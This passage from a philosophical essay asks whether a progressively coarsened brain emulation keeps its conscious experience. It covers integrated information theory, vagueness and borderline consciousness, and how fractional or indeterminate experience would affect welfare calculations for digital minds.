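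If proponents of integrated information theory are right, the reference emulation never had normal experience on an ordinary computer, so coarse-graining has nothing to remove. Replacing 64-bit numbers with 8-bit ones changes the software but not the transistors or their wiring, so Φ would probably change little. Mira's experience would have vanished earlier, when the engineers moved her from neurons to chips.

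Shanahan attacks this conclusion with a version of gradual replacement in which an external computer takes over the processing, so the physical feedback loops disappear along with the neurons. He thinks consciousness could vanish at a threshold, fade or persist, and that Tononi and Koch are committed to fading because Φ would fall gradually. He then imagines that the patient is Tononi, who doesn't know about the operation. The result, Twin Tononi, still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan of his inactive neurons, he has to distrust the scan, deny his own consciousness or give up his objection to conscious computers. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, and Tononi and Koch would have to say that Twin Tononi was wrong.

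Shanahan also imagines that someone tortures Twin Tononi, wipes the memory and then restores the biological brain. According to Tononi's theory, nobody would suffer, so he should accept $10,000 to go through it. Shanahan doubts that anyone would. But Tononi could believe his theory and still sensibly refuse, because even if he were 95% sure of it, he would be accepting a 5% chance of being tortured.

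A better objection concerns how Tononi knows that he is conscious. A system that calculated its own Φ would correctly report, after the replacement, that it had lost consciousness, but people don't form beliefs about their consciousness that way. Tononi and his twin say the same things because of the same causes, and the value of Φ is not among them. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) argues that this undermines the theory's starting point, which is that each person's own experience certainly exists. If a system without experience can be just as certain, the certainty is weak evidence of experience. A defender could answer that having an experience gives its owner a justification that the twin lacks, whatever causes the two of them to speak. But that would separate what people are justified in believing from everything that leads them to say it,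 which is a serious weakness in a scientific theory.

The theory makes more predictions about Mira if the engineers build her from physical artificial neurons, wired together like a brain. Moon and Pae point out that the theory doesn't restrict experience to biological material. In such a system, changes to the wiring or noise in the parts would change Φ.

Two lamps that swap states at every tick show how noise would reduce information. If the left lamp is on and the right one is off, reliable wiring makes the next state certain to be the reverse. Without knowledge of the present state, all four combinations would be equally likely, at 25% each. In this theory, information is the distance between those two sets of probabilities. If each lamp errs 10% of the time, the reversed state has a probability of 81% and the others have 9%, 9% and 1%. At an error rate of 50%, all four are back to 25%,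 leaving no information to integrate. The decline is smooth, with no single step at which all the information disappears.

But the theory also has a rule that could make experience change abruptly. When several overlapping sets of parts have some Φ, only the set with the most is conscious. Suppose that Mira's whole artificial brain has a Φ of 10, while its left half alone has 9.9. The engineers slightly weaken the connections between the halves, and the Φ of the whole drops to 9.8. The highest Φ has fallen by only 0.1, from 10 to 9.9, but it now belongs to the left half. The single subject who saw the entire basketball court would have been replaced by one in the left half, and perhaps another in the right half. Moon and Pae add that if two sets tied for the highest value, the theory wouldn't determine which was conscious.

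This could happen without Mira's activity collapsing, and her behaviour might hardly change. The jump comes from the theory's own rule about which set counts, so Chalmers's objection to brute discontinuities applies directly. The silent network is different because a smooth law could connect its falling activity with vanishing experience.

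## Could it be indeterminate whether a degraded emulation has experience?

There may be no answer to whether Mira still has experience at step 413. Experience could be present at the start of the series and absent at the end without any single step having ended it, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any particular hair making him bald.

### How a word can have borderline cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" clearly applies to a man of 195 cm and clearly doesn't apply to one of 165 cm, but a man of 178 cm is a borderline case. Someone could know his exact height and speak perfect English and still be unable to say whether he is tall.

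On one view, "he is tall" is neither true nor false in such a case. Supervaluationists explain this truth-value gap by considering all the acceptable ways to make "tall" precise, say by setting the cut-off at any height from 175 to 185 cm. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So "he is tall" has no truth value for the man of 178 cm, but "he is tall or he isn't" is true. Some supervaluationists also give sentences degrees of truth, according to the share of sharpenings that make them true. "He is tall" would then be true to degree 0.3.

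On this view, the sentence "there is a height at which men start to be tall" is true, because every sharpening has a cut-off. Yet, oddly, no sentence that names a particular height as the starting point is true.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that there is an exact height at which men start to be tall, and that nobody can find out what it is. On this view, every sentence about tallness is true or false, and a borderline case is just one where we can't know which.

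### Between fading and sudden loss

Mogensen uses vagueness to escape Chalmers's choice between fading experience, which would make the half-silicon Joe badly wrong about himself, and a sudden loss. He describes a chain in which neither happens:

1. At first, the subject determinately has the original experience, a vivid view of the basketball game.
2. Further along, it is indeterminate whether he has that experience, and determinate that he has no other.
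3. At the end, he determinately has neither that experience nor any other.

At the middle stage, it is indeterminate whether the subject has any experience. But he never determinately sees pink where he used to see red, because the only experience he might be having is the original one. If vagueness produces truth-value gaps, no sentence of the form "this subject has the experience and the next one doesn't" is true.

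Mogensen also gives a reason someone might believe this. On a biological theory, experience is a kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is liquid H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Seeing the game is then one large pattern of brain activity. As the chips go in, the pattern keeps its shape, but it becomes doubtful whether it still counts as *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it determinately holds no bronze of anyone else.

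Suppose that an acceptable sharpening of "brain activity" can require anywhere from 40% to 80% of the active matter to be neural. If half of Joe's active matter is neural, he meets a quarter of the possible requirements, so it is true to degree 0.25 that he sees the game. On the sharpenings he meets, he sees vivid red and is right to say so. On the others, like Robot, he is not a conscious subject. So no sharpening makes Joe a conscious subject who is mistaken about his experience.

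Joe would still be wrong if he claimed to be determinately conscious. Mogensen isn't worried by this, because anyone who rejects Chalmers's principle already accepts that Robot falsely claims to be conscious. Chalmers's premise about self-knowledge generalizes from people we have observed. None of them is an agreed case of indeterminate consciousness, so we can't use the premise to infer what such a person would believe.

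### Why the experience has to stand or fall as a whole

The surgeons might replace all the visual neurons before any others. A biological theorist would then naturally say that Joe can still hear the crowd but no longer sees anything. If so, Joe is wrong when he praises the uniforms, and Chalmers's argument works again.

To avoid this, Mogensen assumes what he calls neural holism. On this view, the neurons that carry the sound of the crowd produce an experience of sound only as part of a brain-wide pattern that ties together sight, sound and everything else the person is aware of. So if it is indeterminate whether the whole pattern is brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything, and he can't lose his sight while determinately keeping his hearing.

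This doesn't imply that people with damage to the visual cortex have no experience. Their brain-wide pattern lacks visual information but is made entirely of neurons, so they determinately have an experience without sight. In Joe's brain, by contrast, the chips still feed visual information into the pattern.

Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism, the view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to her total experience at that moment. One argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains why someone who sees the uniforms and hears the crowd has a single experience that includes both. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so it would be awkward for him to reject this part of the reply. Someone who accepts Lamme's local theory of visual experience might reject it. But that theory allows experiences that people can't report,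 which gives its supporters a separate reason to doubt Chalmers's premise.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his reply. Given holism, a biological theorist would also have to accept that chips can support vivid colour as long as there are enough neurons elsewhere. Suppose the visual neurons make up a fifth of the pattern. After the surgeons replace them with chips, the pattern is still 80% neural, which satisfies every sharpening. Joe then determinately sees the uniforms, although everything that processes the colours is silicon.

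### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Epistemicists can't give this reply. If "brain activity" has an exact boundary, replacing some particular neuron ends a vivid experience. Supervaluationists may feel uneasy too, since they accept that there is a last subject with the experience, even though no statement identifying that subject is true. Mogensen therefore also argues that a sudden loss would be less absurd than Chalmers thinks.

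He imagines repeatedly writing out a sentence about a man called Teru who is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard each time until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow for as long as the sentence can be read. The vehicle, meaning the thing that carries the content, fades gradually, while the content stays the same until it disappears.

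Mogensen suggests that experience could work in the same way. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky. If introspection mainly gives us the content of our experience, then Joe can be right about everything he notices even when the experience itself is nearly gone.

The analogy helps show how a small physical change could have an all-or-nothing effect, but it is less convincing for a headache. Pencil marks mean something only because people can read them, so it doesn't seem mysterious that a scrawl stops being a sentence when it becomes too faint to read. A headache doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it, so if Joe's head hurts as much as ever just before the last step, it is still hard to see why replacing one more neuron should end the pain.

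### From changed material to changed organization

If Mira's experience depends on her functional organization, the vague question is whether she still has that organization. It can't be whether her activity counts as brain activity, because the material stays the same throughout her series.

The simulated cell from earlier shows how this could be vague. With an input of 1.2, it should fire every 35.8 ms. Suppose it plays its original role if its firing interval is close enough to that figure, and different acceptable standards of "close enough" put the maximum error anywhere from 10% to 30%.

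| Time step | Firing interval | Error | Share of standards it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 35 ms | 2% | All |
| 10 ms | 30 ms | 16% | 69% |
| 20 ms | 20 ms | 44% | None |

With 10 ms steps, it is indeterminate whether the cell still plays its role. If all of Mira's cells are like this, it could be indeterminate whether she has her original organization, and therefore whether she has her original experience.

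But this doesn't show that it is indeterminate whether she has any experience. Mogensen could rule out other experiences because the pattern of activity stays the same throughout the replacement chain, whereas coarse-graining changes the pattern. An emulation that no longer clearly has the organization for seeing 64 greys may clearly have the organization for seeing 16. Similarly, if the bronze Aristotle were worn down by centuries of rain instead of turned to gold, it might become indeterminate whether it was a statue of Aristotle, but it would still be a statue of a bearded man.

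So for most of the series, the indeterminacy is probably about *which* experience Mira has, which is much less controversial than indeterminacy about whether she has any. Schwitzgebel (2023) points out in *Borderline consciousness* that someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles. The image's content is indeterminate, but the person is determinately having an experience.

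The adaptation works better for runs on unreliable hardware in which no gate happens to make an error. Such a run goes through exactly the same states as it would on perfect gates. Someone who thinks these states determine what the experience is like can say that the only experience there could be is the original one, as in Joe's case. She can then say that when the gates are moderately unreliable, it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the program, and so whether there is any experience.

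It also works near the end of the series, where there may be no poorer experience left for Mira to have. Suppose global workspace theory is true. In a badly damaged emulation, information might reach the system for speech but not the one for planning. Schwitzgebel argues in a blog post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, that an artificial system need not make information available either everywhere or nowhere. Ignition could also be partial, and he thinks such a state might be neither determinately conscious nor determinately not. A network with a tipping point would leave less room for such states.

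David Papineau has described another source of indeterminacy, which Schwitzgebel distinguishes from borderline cases. Papineau compares "conscious" to a word for whale oil in a community that later starts using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. If nobody settled whether the word meant a substance from whales or anything that looked and worked that way, there is no answer to whether it covers the new product. Our use of "conscious" might likewise leave open whether it refers to local loops in the visual cortex or to brain-wide sharing of information. An emulation that had kept all of one and lost all of the other would then be an indeterminate case, even though it wouldn't be halfway along any scale. Schwitzgebel is less sure that this happens. He thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious property that pains, sights and vivid thoughts share, and that only the edges of this property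 are vague.

### A degree of truth is not an amount of experience

If it is true to degree 0.69 that Mira sees the game, she doesn't have 0.69 of an experience. Mogensen distinguishes his view from Bostrom's on this point. In the earlier version of the paper, he illustrates the difference well with the sentence "Someone is in pain", which presumably doesn't become truer when a second person is in pain, although there is then more pain.

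Suppose there are ten identical copies of Mira. If each has 0.69 of an experience, the total is 6.9 experiences. If instead "She has the experience" is true of each copy to degree 0.69, then the total is ten on 69% of the sharpenings and zero on the rest, never 6.9. Making more copies also leaves "Someone sees the game" true only to degree 0.69.

The figure 0.69 depends on how we count the acceptable standards, just as Bostrom's fractions depend on which measure of reliability we choose. The choice matters less here because it affects only how we describe a borderline case, while a different measure of reliability would change Bostrom's estimate of how much pain the world contains.

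Degrees of truth are also different from degrees of consciousness. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares experience to a light that can be bright or dim. If a lamp gives off any light, it is simply true that it is on. Simon likewise accepts that experience varies in intensity, but denies that this gives claims about consciousness degrees of truth.

### The case against borderline experience

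Many philosophers share the intuition behind Simon's lamp that a dim light is definitely a light, which suggests that any uncertainty about marginal minds comes from our lack of access to them. A reviewer of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* presents this intuition as part of a puzzle, because physicalism, the view that everything is physical, seems to require consciousness itself to be indeterminate.

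Michael Antony argues for the intuition in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He thinks that to grasp a vague concept, we must be able to imagine a series of cases that runs from clear instances to clear non-instances by small changes in some property. For baldness, that property is the amount of hair. According to Schwitzgebel's account of the argument, Antony finds no such property for consciousness. Having a point of view won't do, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain structure won't do either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between theories that tie it to the brain and theories that don't. Antony concludes that the concept is sharp. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), he argues that if the concept is both sharp and correct, common versions of familiar theories of consciousness are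 false, including the theory that experiences are identical with brain states.

Simon thinks that Antony's requirement needs more defence and replaces it with the requirement that every borderline case have some description from which a competent speaker can see why it is borderline. "5 feet 10 inches" is such a description for "tall", if the comparison is with ordinary European men. No physical description of a degraded Mira, such as her error rates or how far information spreads in her brain, meets this requirement, because someone can coherently suppose that a system which fits it is a zombie, with no experience. A description of how things seem as one falls asleep doesn't meet it either, because it is compatible with a sharp cut-off that the sleeper can't detect.

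This argument depends on the premise that zombies are conceivable, which Chalmers accepts. Simon also allows a possible exception. If matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe, and that nature explains consciousness, people might one day have the concepts to describe a borderline case.

### The case for it

Schwitzgebel replies that both arguments rest on a hasty inference that if we can't describe something, it doesn't exist. People in 1500 poorly understood gold and what it is to be alive, but their words still referred to real things, and "alive" turned out to have borderline cases they hadn't expected.

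He also thinks the intuition comes from trying to imagine what it would be like to be a borderline case. We end up imagining either some dim experience or nothing. The attempt is bound to fail, because there isn't determinately anything it is like to be a borderline case. He compares this to a child rejecting imaginary numbers because she can't picture 3i sheep.

His own argument works by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or some cases are indeterminate. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive and argues that they don't fully avoid the problem. Even someone who thinks single electrons are conscious has to say which combinations of particles are conscious.

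That leaves the sharp line, which could take two forms. In one, a rich experience appears all at once, as ice does in cooling water. But ice takes time to form, so a perfectly sharp line would have to be sharper than the underlying physical processes. And if memory, attention and self-knowledge changed only slightly while experience went from absent to rich, experience would seem to have almost no effect on anything.

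Alternatively, the smallest possible amount of experience might appear, which Schwitzgebel calls a luminous penny. Having a penny is discretely different from having none, even though the amount is tiny. He objects that it is hard to say which creature would have only a penny. A lizard's eyes give it a detailed view of its surroundings, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. In Mira's case, a brain-sized emulation with millions of interacting parts is also an odd place to find the simplest possible experience. The engineers could keep coarsening it until only a few parts were left, but anyone who said the penny disappears at that point would have to believe that very simple machines are conscious.

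As Schwitzgebel describes Tye's view, all matter has a sharp, basic property, which Tye calls consciousness*, and a creature is conscious if matter with this property is arranged in the right way. Whether it is arranged that way can be vague, even though the property itself is sharp. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new fundamental property to nature to satisfy an intuition that we have good reason to distrust.

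An epistemicist can accept almost all of this and still say that a sharp line exists. Williamson explains our ignorance of such lines partly by how words get their meaning. If people had used "tall" a little differently, its cut-off would have been slightly higher or lower and nobody would have noticed, so a correct guess at it would only be luck. This is plausible for "tall", where the exact line doesn't matter to anyone, but it is stranger for Mira, because it seems that whether she is in pain at step 413 can't depend on how English speakers use a word. Supervaluationists face a similar complaint, since they treat the answer as something we could settle by making the word more precise.

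Whether this complaint succeeds depends on whether there is more to know about Mira than her organization. A physicalist can say that a full description of her organization leaves nothing out. We can choose whether to apply "experience" to her, as we can choose whether to call a 178 cm man tall, and neither choice changes the facts. The opponent thinks the description leaves out how things are for her, which no decision about words could settle. Mogensen points out that the opponent's view comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because experience depends on something vague on virtually any mainstream theory of its physical basis. That includes theories on which experience depends on organization, as long as having the organization is a matter of degree.

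Dualists can more easily deny that it could be indeterminate whether something has experience. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that dualists who think vagueness is a feature of language must hold that it is never vague whether something is conscious. Chalmers, a dualist, shares the intuition that there are no borderline cases, and he also rejects sudden jumps from rich experience to none. That leaves him with something like the luminous penny. In *The Conscious Mind* he extended this reasoning to the thermostat, suggesting that it might have a very simple experience.

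## What does each answer imply for counting welfare?

Suppose the engineers have enough computing power to run Mira's reference emulation for one more good day, with a welfare of 10. Welfare is how well things go for whoever is living the life. The same computing power could instead run ten copies of a cruder emulation from further along the series for a day. If the engineers care only about how much welfare they create, whether they should run the one or the ten depends on what has happened to experience by that point in the series.

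| What has happened to experience | Total for ten good days | Total for ten days of pain | The ten outweigh the one if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unchanged | 100 | −100 | Always |
| It has lost detail, leaving a welfare of w each | 10w | 10w | w is above 1, or below −1 for pain |
| Its quantity has fallen to q | 100q | −100q | q is above 0.1 |
| It has vanished, with probability p | 100(1 − p) on average | −100(1 − p) on average | p is below 0.9 |
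| It is indeterminate whether any is left | 100 or 0, depending on the sharpening | −100 or 0, depending on the sharpening | No determinate answer |

The saving is so large that the crude copies have more total experience in most of these cases. If each has 0.3 of an experience, they total 30, three times as much as the reference emulation. At 0.1 each, they would only equal it. If the engineers instead think there is a 0.7 probability that the crude copies feel nothing, and a 0.3 probability that each has a full experience, the expected total is still 30.

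The column for pain could describe a medical experiment that needs suffering subjects. The reference emulation's day would then have a welfare of −10, and the engineers should choose the option whose total is closer to zero. At a quantity of 0.3, the ten copies together suffer three times as much as the reference emulation, so the engineers should run the reference emulation. At 0.05, the ten copies together suffer half as much, so the engineers should run them instead. If the engineers wrongly believe that the crude copies feel nothing, they pass up 90 units of welfare in the first choice but cause 90 extra units of suffering in this one.

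Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use similar arithmetic to compare humans with digital minds. They write that if the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. The same energy would support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If the two kinds of mind differed only in quantity of experience, the argument would fail only if a digital mind had less than 1/120 as much experience per month as a human.

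All these totals assume that welfare depends on experience. On another view, a life goes well if the person's preferences are satisfied, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can attribute preferences to a machine without settling whether it is conscious. A crude Mira who hasn't reached the breaking point has nearly the same preferences as the reference emulation, so on this view ten of her would total about 100, even if none of them felt anything.

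### Where in the series is the total highest?

The engineers could also run a hundred or a thousand copies of an even cruder emulation. Shulman and Bostrom ask more generally what size of mind gives the most welfare for a given budget, considering everything from insect-like minds to ones with more computing power than all of humanity. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, a huge number of tiny minds gives the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do.

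Let the reference emulation cost 1, and let an emulation that costs c have a welfare of 10cᵃ. A budget of 1 pays for 1/c of these emulations, so their total welfare is

10cᵃ⁻¹

If a is 0.5, each of the ten copies has a welfare of about 3.2, for a total of about 32. A hundred copies at a hundredth of the cost would have a welfare of 1 each, for a total of 100, so the engineers should keep making the emulation cruder. If a is 1.5, the ten copies have a total welfare of only about 3.2, and the engineers should run the reference emulation, or a more detailed one if they can.

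Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the mind that produced welfare most efficiently turned out to be about the size of a human one. A degradation series gives more reason to expect a peak in welfare per unit of compute, since an emulation with too few parts stops working as a mind. If experience stays constant until that breaking point, the peak is just before it. If experience vanishes at a sharp edge, the peak is just before the edge, but the engineers may have no way to tell where the edge is. A policy of running the emulation that uses the least compute while still behaving normally would then be very risky, because a small mistake about the edge's location would reduce total welfare from its highest value to zero.

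### A poorer day may be better or worse

Suppose Mira's good day consists of pleasures worth 14, from a novel and a friend's jokes, and pains worth 4, from a bad tooth. A crude copy might still get most of its enjoyment, or it might lose the fine distinctions that make the novel and the jokes worth having. If its pleasures fall to 6 and the toothache stays at 4, each copy has a welfare of 2 and the ten copies have 20 in total. If the pleasures fall to 3, each copy has more pain than pleasure, with a welfare of −1, and the total is −10.

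A fall in quantity couldn't do this. At 0.3, the pleasures count as 4.2 and the pains as 1.2, so the day is still worth 3. A good day stays good however small the fraction. The engineers could therefore be badly misled if they treated lost detail as a smaller quantity.

They also need to know where zero is. Suppose they rate each crude day at 3, but the true boundary between a good day and a bad one is also at 3, not at 0. Then the ten crude days are worth nothing, while the reference emulation's day is still worth 7. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value* agenda says that judging whether lives are good or bad overall requires a scale with a privileged zero, which is hard to find even for humans. Researchers sometimes treat the midpoint of one widely used survey scale as neutral, and most people place themselves below it. But there is reason to think that people consider a life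 worth living at scores well below the midpoint.

Some detail may matter very little to welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the human cortex processes high-resolution visual information, yet people with blurry vision, or none, seem to be just as aware as people with excellent eyesight. If so, Mira could lose most of her greys and keep nearly all of her welfare. But Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that one of two equally intense experiences can be bigger and so contain more welfare, much as a larger population does when everyone in it feels the same. He uses the visual field as one analogy. If he is right, an emulation that loses part of its visual field or its bodily sensations might have less welfare even if everything it still feels is as intense as before.

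Coarseness might even make a pain less bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, considers minds that experience pain at a lower temporal resolution, so that its peaks and troughs average out. Some philosophers think that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. If it rises with the square of intensity, a throb that alternates between intensities of 8 and 2 has an average badness of 34. A crude emulation that blends the two into a steady 5 reduces the badness to 25. Mogensen calls this kind of averaging a conjecture, and it wouldn't make an already steady pain less bad.

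Pain could also get worse. A crude emulation might have only four levels of pain where the reference emulation had 64, so that a moderately bad toothache is the worst pain it can feel. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik compares Harry, a human with a sore knee, and Sam, a snail that receives an electric shock. Each has 50 neurons signalling pain. Harry hardly notices his knee because he also has 500 signals of enjoyment, while Sam has only 5 and recoils. Perhaps what matters is how bad a signal is relative to everything else the animal can feel.

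Taken to an extreme, this idea implies that a system with only two states, pain and no pain, suffers as much as anything can whenever it is in pain. Tomasik mentions the branch predictor, a small circuit that guesses which instruction a computer will need next. A wrong guess is its worst possible outcome, but almost nobody thinks a wrong guess matters much. Carl Shulman also replied that if Harry's feelings became ten times weaker, Harry could still remember the stronger ones and say they had been worse. Crude Mira has the reference emulation's memories, so she might be able to make the same comparison if the coarsening left them intact.

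### Three-tenths of a pain

If the crude copies run on unreliable parts and have only 0.3 of an experience each, their pain is as intense as the reference emulation's, but Bostrom would say there is less of it, as there is when fewer people are in pain. If a painkiller could treat either one ordinary subject or four subjects at 0.3, anyone who thinks that more sufferers make things worse should give it to the four, because their experiences add up to 1.2 and the ordinary subject has 1.

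Someone could object that each of the four is having a whole pain, as far as she can tell. Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, proposes a principle that supports the objection, which is that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. Mira can't tell a lucky run on unreliable gates from a run on perfect ones, so the principle gives both the same weight and rules out a weight of 0.3.

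Bostrom could answer that we can't tell from the inside how many of us there are, either. A woman with a headache can't feel whether an exact copy of her in the next room has one too, but the second headache still adds to the total. Mogensen raises a related problem for arguments from what people can tell. Someone who has been in pain for one minute, with false memories of five more, may be unable to distinguish her situation from that of someone who has been in pain for all six, though the six minutes are plainly worse. The lucky run doesn't involve false memories, but Mogensen's case is still a reason not to infer equal welfare just because a subject would say the same thing in both situations. Tomasik later came to think his principle slightly inadequate, partly because it doesn't say how much detail a simulation needs before it counts as a version of your brain, which someone applying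 it to a degradation series would need to know.

The bigger difficulty is finding the fraction. For parts with a 10% error rate, one measure of reliability gave 0.53 and another gave 0.80, so ten crude copies in pain would total −53 or −80. The engineers can ignore the difference if the alternative is one reference emulation at −10, because the crude copies are worse by either measure. But if the alternative is six reference emulations at −60, the crude copies are better by the first measure and worse by the second.

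### Counting the same loss twice

Pain can be reduced in intensity or in quantity, and the two are easy to confuse. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists them separately. On its tentative list, the quantity of experience may depend on the number of copies, how long an experience lasts and how unambiguously a system carries out the relevant computation. The quality of experience includes how strong a pleasure or pain is and how much the subject is aware of.

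Suppose the reference emulation rates its toothache at 10 and a crude copy rates the same toothache at 4. An engineer records an intensity of 4, reasons that such a faint pain must belong to a barely conscious mind, gives the copy a quantity of experience of 0.4, and multiplies to get 1.6. She has discounted the pain twice for a single drop in intensity. A change in quantity doesn't change how a pain feels, so the copy's lower rating can't be evidence of a lower quantity. She would need other evidence, such as a finding that the hardware's basic parts are unreliable.

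Other mistaken discounts can arise in the same way. If Mira's experience is present for 18 seconds in every minute, she suffers for 30% of the time, and an engineer who has already counted only that time shouldn't also call her three-tenths conscious. The engineer also shouldn't treat a 30% chance that a copy is conscious as a quantity of 0.3. The expected totals are the same, but more careful tests could raise the probability to 1, whereas learning more wouldn't change a quantity of 0.3.

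Some philosophers would add another multiplier. Shelly Kagan, as Shulman and Bostrom describe his view, thinks that the same interest counts for more or less depending on the moral status of whoever has it, and that status depends on psychological capacities. A crude copy with half of Mira's capacities might then have half her status. If its experience also had half the intensity and half the quantity, a pain of 10 would count as 1.25. That could be right if all three have really fallen by half. But if the engineers are inferring all three reductions from the copy's crudeness alone, the figure is far too low.

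### Does a lower degree of consciousness make pain matter less?

If consciousness comes in degrees, as Lee argues it may, a crude copy's welfare might be discounted for a different reason. The copy might have one whole experience, with a pain as intense as the original's, and yet be less conscious of it. The *Mind and Value* agenda leaves open whether this would affect how bad the pain is.

One reason to think so is that pain in an unconscious system isn't bad, at least if welfare depends on experience. If pain is fully bad in a fully conscious system and not bad at all in an unconscious one, it seems odd for it to be fully bad at every degree in between. *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* makes a similar point about weighting minds by their complexity. Counting all minds equally above some minimum produces absurd cases at the boundary, where a trivial change takes a creature from no weight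 to full weight. A weight that rises smoothly with complexity avoids this.

We have no ordinary examples of a pain that hurts exactly as much but matters less because its owner is less conscious. When a sedated patient's toothache bothers her less, we already count that as lower intensity. If she says it is as bad as before, a doctor who gave it half the weight because she was drowsy would be making a mistake. Tomasik notes that people already reject this kind of weighting among humans. Men have slightly bigger brains than women on average, but few people conclude that men's pain counts for more. A defender can reply that humans differ too little for the weighting to show up. Still, without a case in which degree of consciousness varies and intensity doesn't, it is unclear why we would need the extra discount.

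The discount for quantity is easier to defend, because it depends on how much pain there is. We can count one headache as less bad than two without treating the person who has it as less important.

### How many subjects is that?

To apply a total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, we don't need to know how many subjects there are. Ten copies with a quantity of 0.3 each contribute 30 in total, whether we describe them as ten subjects with a welfare of 3 each or as three subjects with a welfare of 10 each. Bostrom leans towards the second description, since he suggests that subjects could also come in fractional degrees.

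On an average view, which measures welfare per subject, the result depends on how the crude copies are described. In a world of 100 people who each have a welfare of 6, adding the reference emulation raises the average to 6.04. Adding all the crude copies instead raises it to 6.12 if they count as three subjects at 10, but lowers it to 5.73 if they count as ten subjects at 3. Bostrom's reading fits the 6.12 figure better, because on that reading the copies' lives go as well as the reference emulation's, but the copies amount to fewer subjects. In a world containing nobody else, however, the average is then 10 whether the engineers run one reference emulation or ten copies, however small a fraction of a subject each copy counts as.

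Views that compare individuals' claims one at a time run into the same problem. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* for blurring the difference between one individual outweighing humans and many doing so together. The crude copies can outweigh the reference emulation only together. If the strongest individual claim should win, and each crude copy stands to gain 3 while the reference emulation stands to gain 10, the reference emulation wins however many copies there are. But if a crude copy is a fraction of a subject who stands to gain 10, its claim may be just as strong, and it is unclear what it means for only three-tenths of someone to make that claim.

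Person-affecting views hold that we have reason to benefit people who exist, but not to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If none of the emulations exists yet, a strict person-affecting view gives the engineers no reason to prefer either option, or to run anything at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it also gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which is why most people reject it. Asymmetric versions do give us reason not to create lives that are bad overall. On these versions, the engineers should avoid creating emulations in pain and, if they have to create some, choose the option with less suffering.

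The choice looks different if the reference emulation, Mira, is already running and the engineers plan to replace her with the ten, because she already exists and could be harmed. If she drops to a quantity of 0.3, the later moments of her life feel no worse. If Bostrom is right that subjects come in fractions, this seems closer to a partial death than to a less happy life, and someone who thinks death harms people will presumably object to it. Shulman and Bostrom also note that an almost exact copy might be a further instance of the same person rather than a new person. If all ten copies are Mira, she may have gained, since there is now three times as much of her life as before.

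Rights are even harder to apply. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel observes that ethical systems based on individual rights need stable, countable persons, and that minds able to divide and merge would challenge those systems. Fractional subjects would also challenge them. Ten copies, each with a quantity of 0.3, could have ten votes or three, and the total view's answer of 30 doesn't settle which.

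### Treating vagueness as a weight

If it is indeterminate whether the crude copies have any experience, it is neither true nor false that running them is better than running the reference emulation. Someone who still wants a figure might use degrees of truth as weights.

This requires an extra assumption, because a degree of truth doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a share. Suppose a man leaves his money to his tall nephews, and it is true to degree 0.3 that Tom is tall. Nothing in the will gives Tom 30% of a share, so the executor has to decide what Tom gets in some other way.

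Tomasik is more open to such weights because he doesn't think there is a hidden fact about which systems are conscious. On his view, "conscious" refers to a cluster of physical processes, and we have to decide how much to care about the ones near its edge. He describes a proposal to care about each process in proportion to how naturally we can interpret it as the kind of computation we value. This gives a definite total, but it measures how much we care rather than how much welfare exists.

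Weighting welfare by how true it is that an emulation feels anything also lets large numbers have a great effect on the total. Notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) on a conversation with Tomasik record his view that things which barely fit a concept, such as electrons, can matter a lot to someone maximizing a total if there are enough of them. In the engineers' case, suppose a very crude emulation has a weight of 0.001 and costs a ten-thousandth as much as the reference emulation. The budget pays for 10,000 of them, and if each has a welfare of 10 before weighting, their weighted total is 100. Ten perfect copies of Mira would have the same total, although it is almost completely false that any of the crude emulations feels anything.

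Another response is to stop basing all value on whether there is experience. The *Mind and Value* agenda cites arguments that some forms of physicalism fit badly with the idea that the line between consciousness and its absence has special moral importance. If the line is vague, perhaps pain is bad because of several features that fade at different rates, such as how strongly it holds attention and how much the subject wants it to stop. The engineers could then compare emulations by those features even when there was no answer to whether an emulation was conscious. They would still have to decide how much each feature mattered.

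### Choosing without knowing which answer is right

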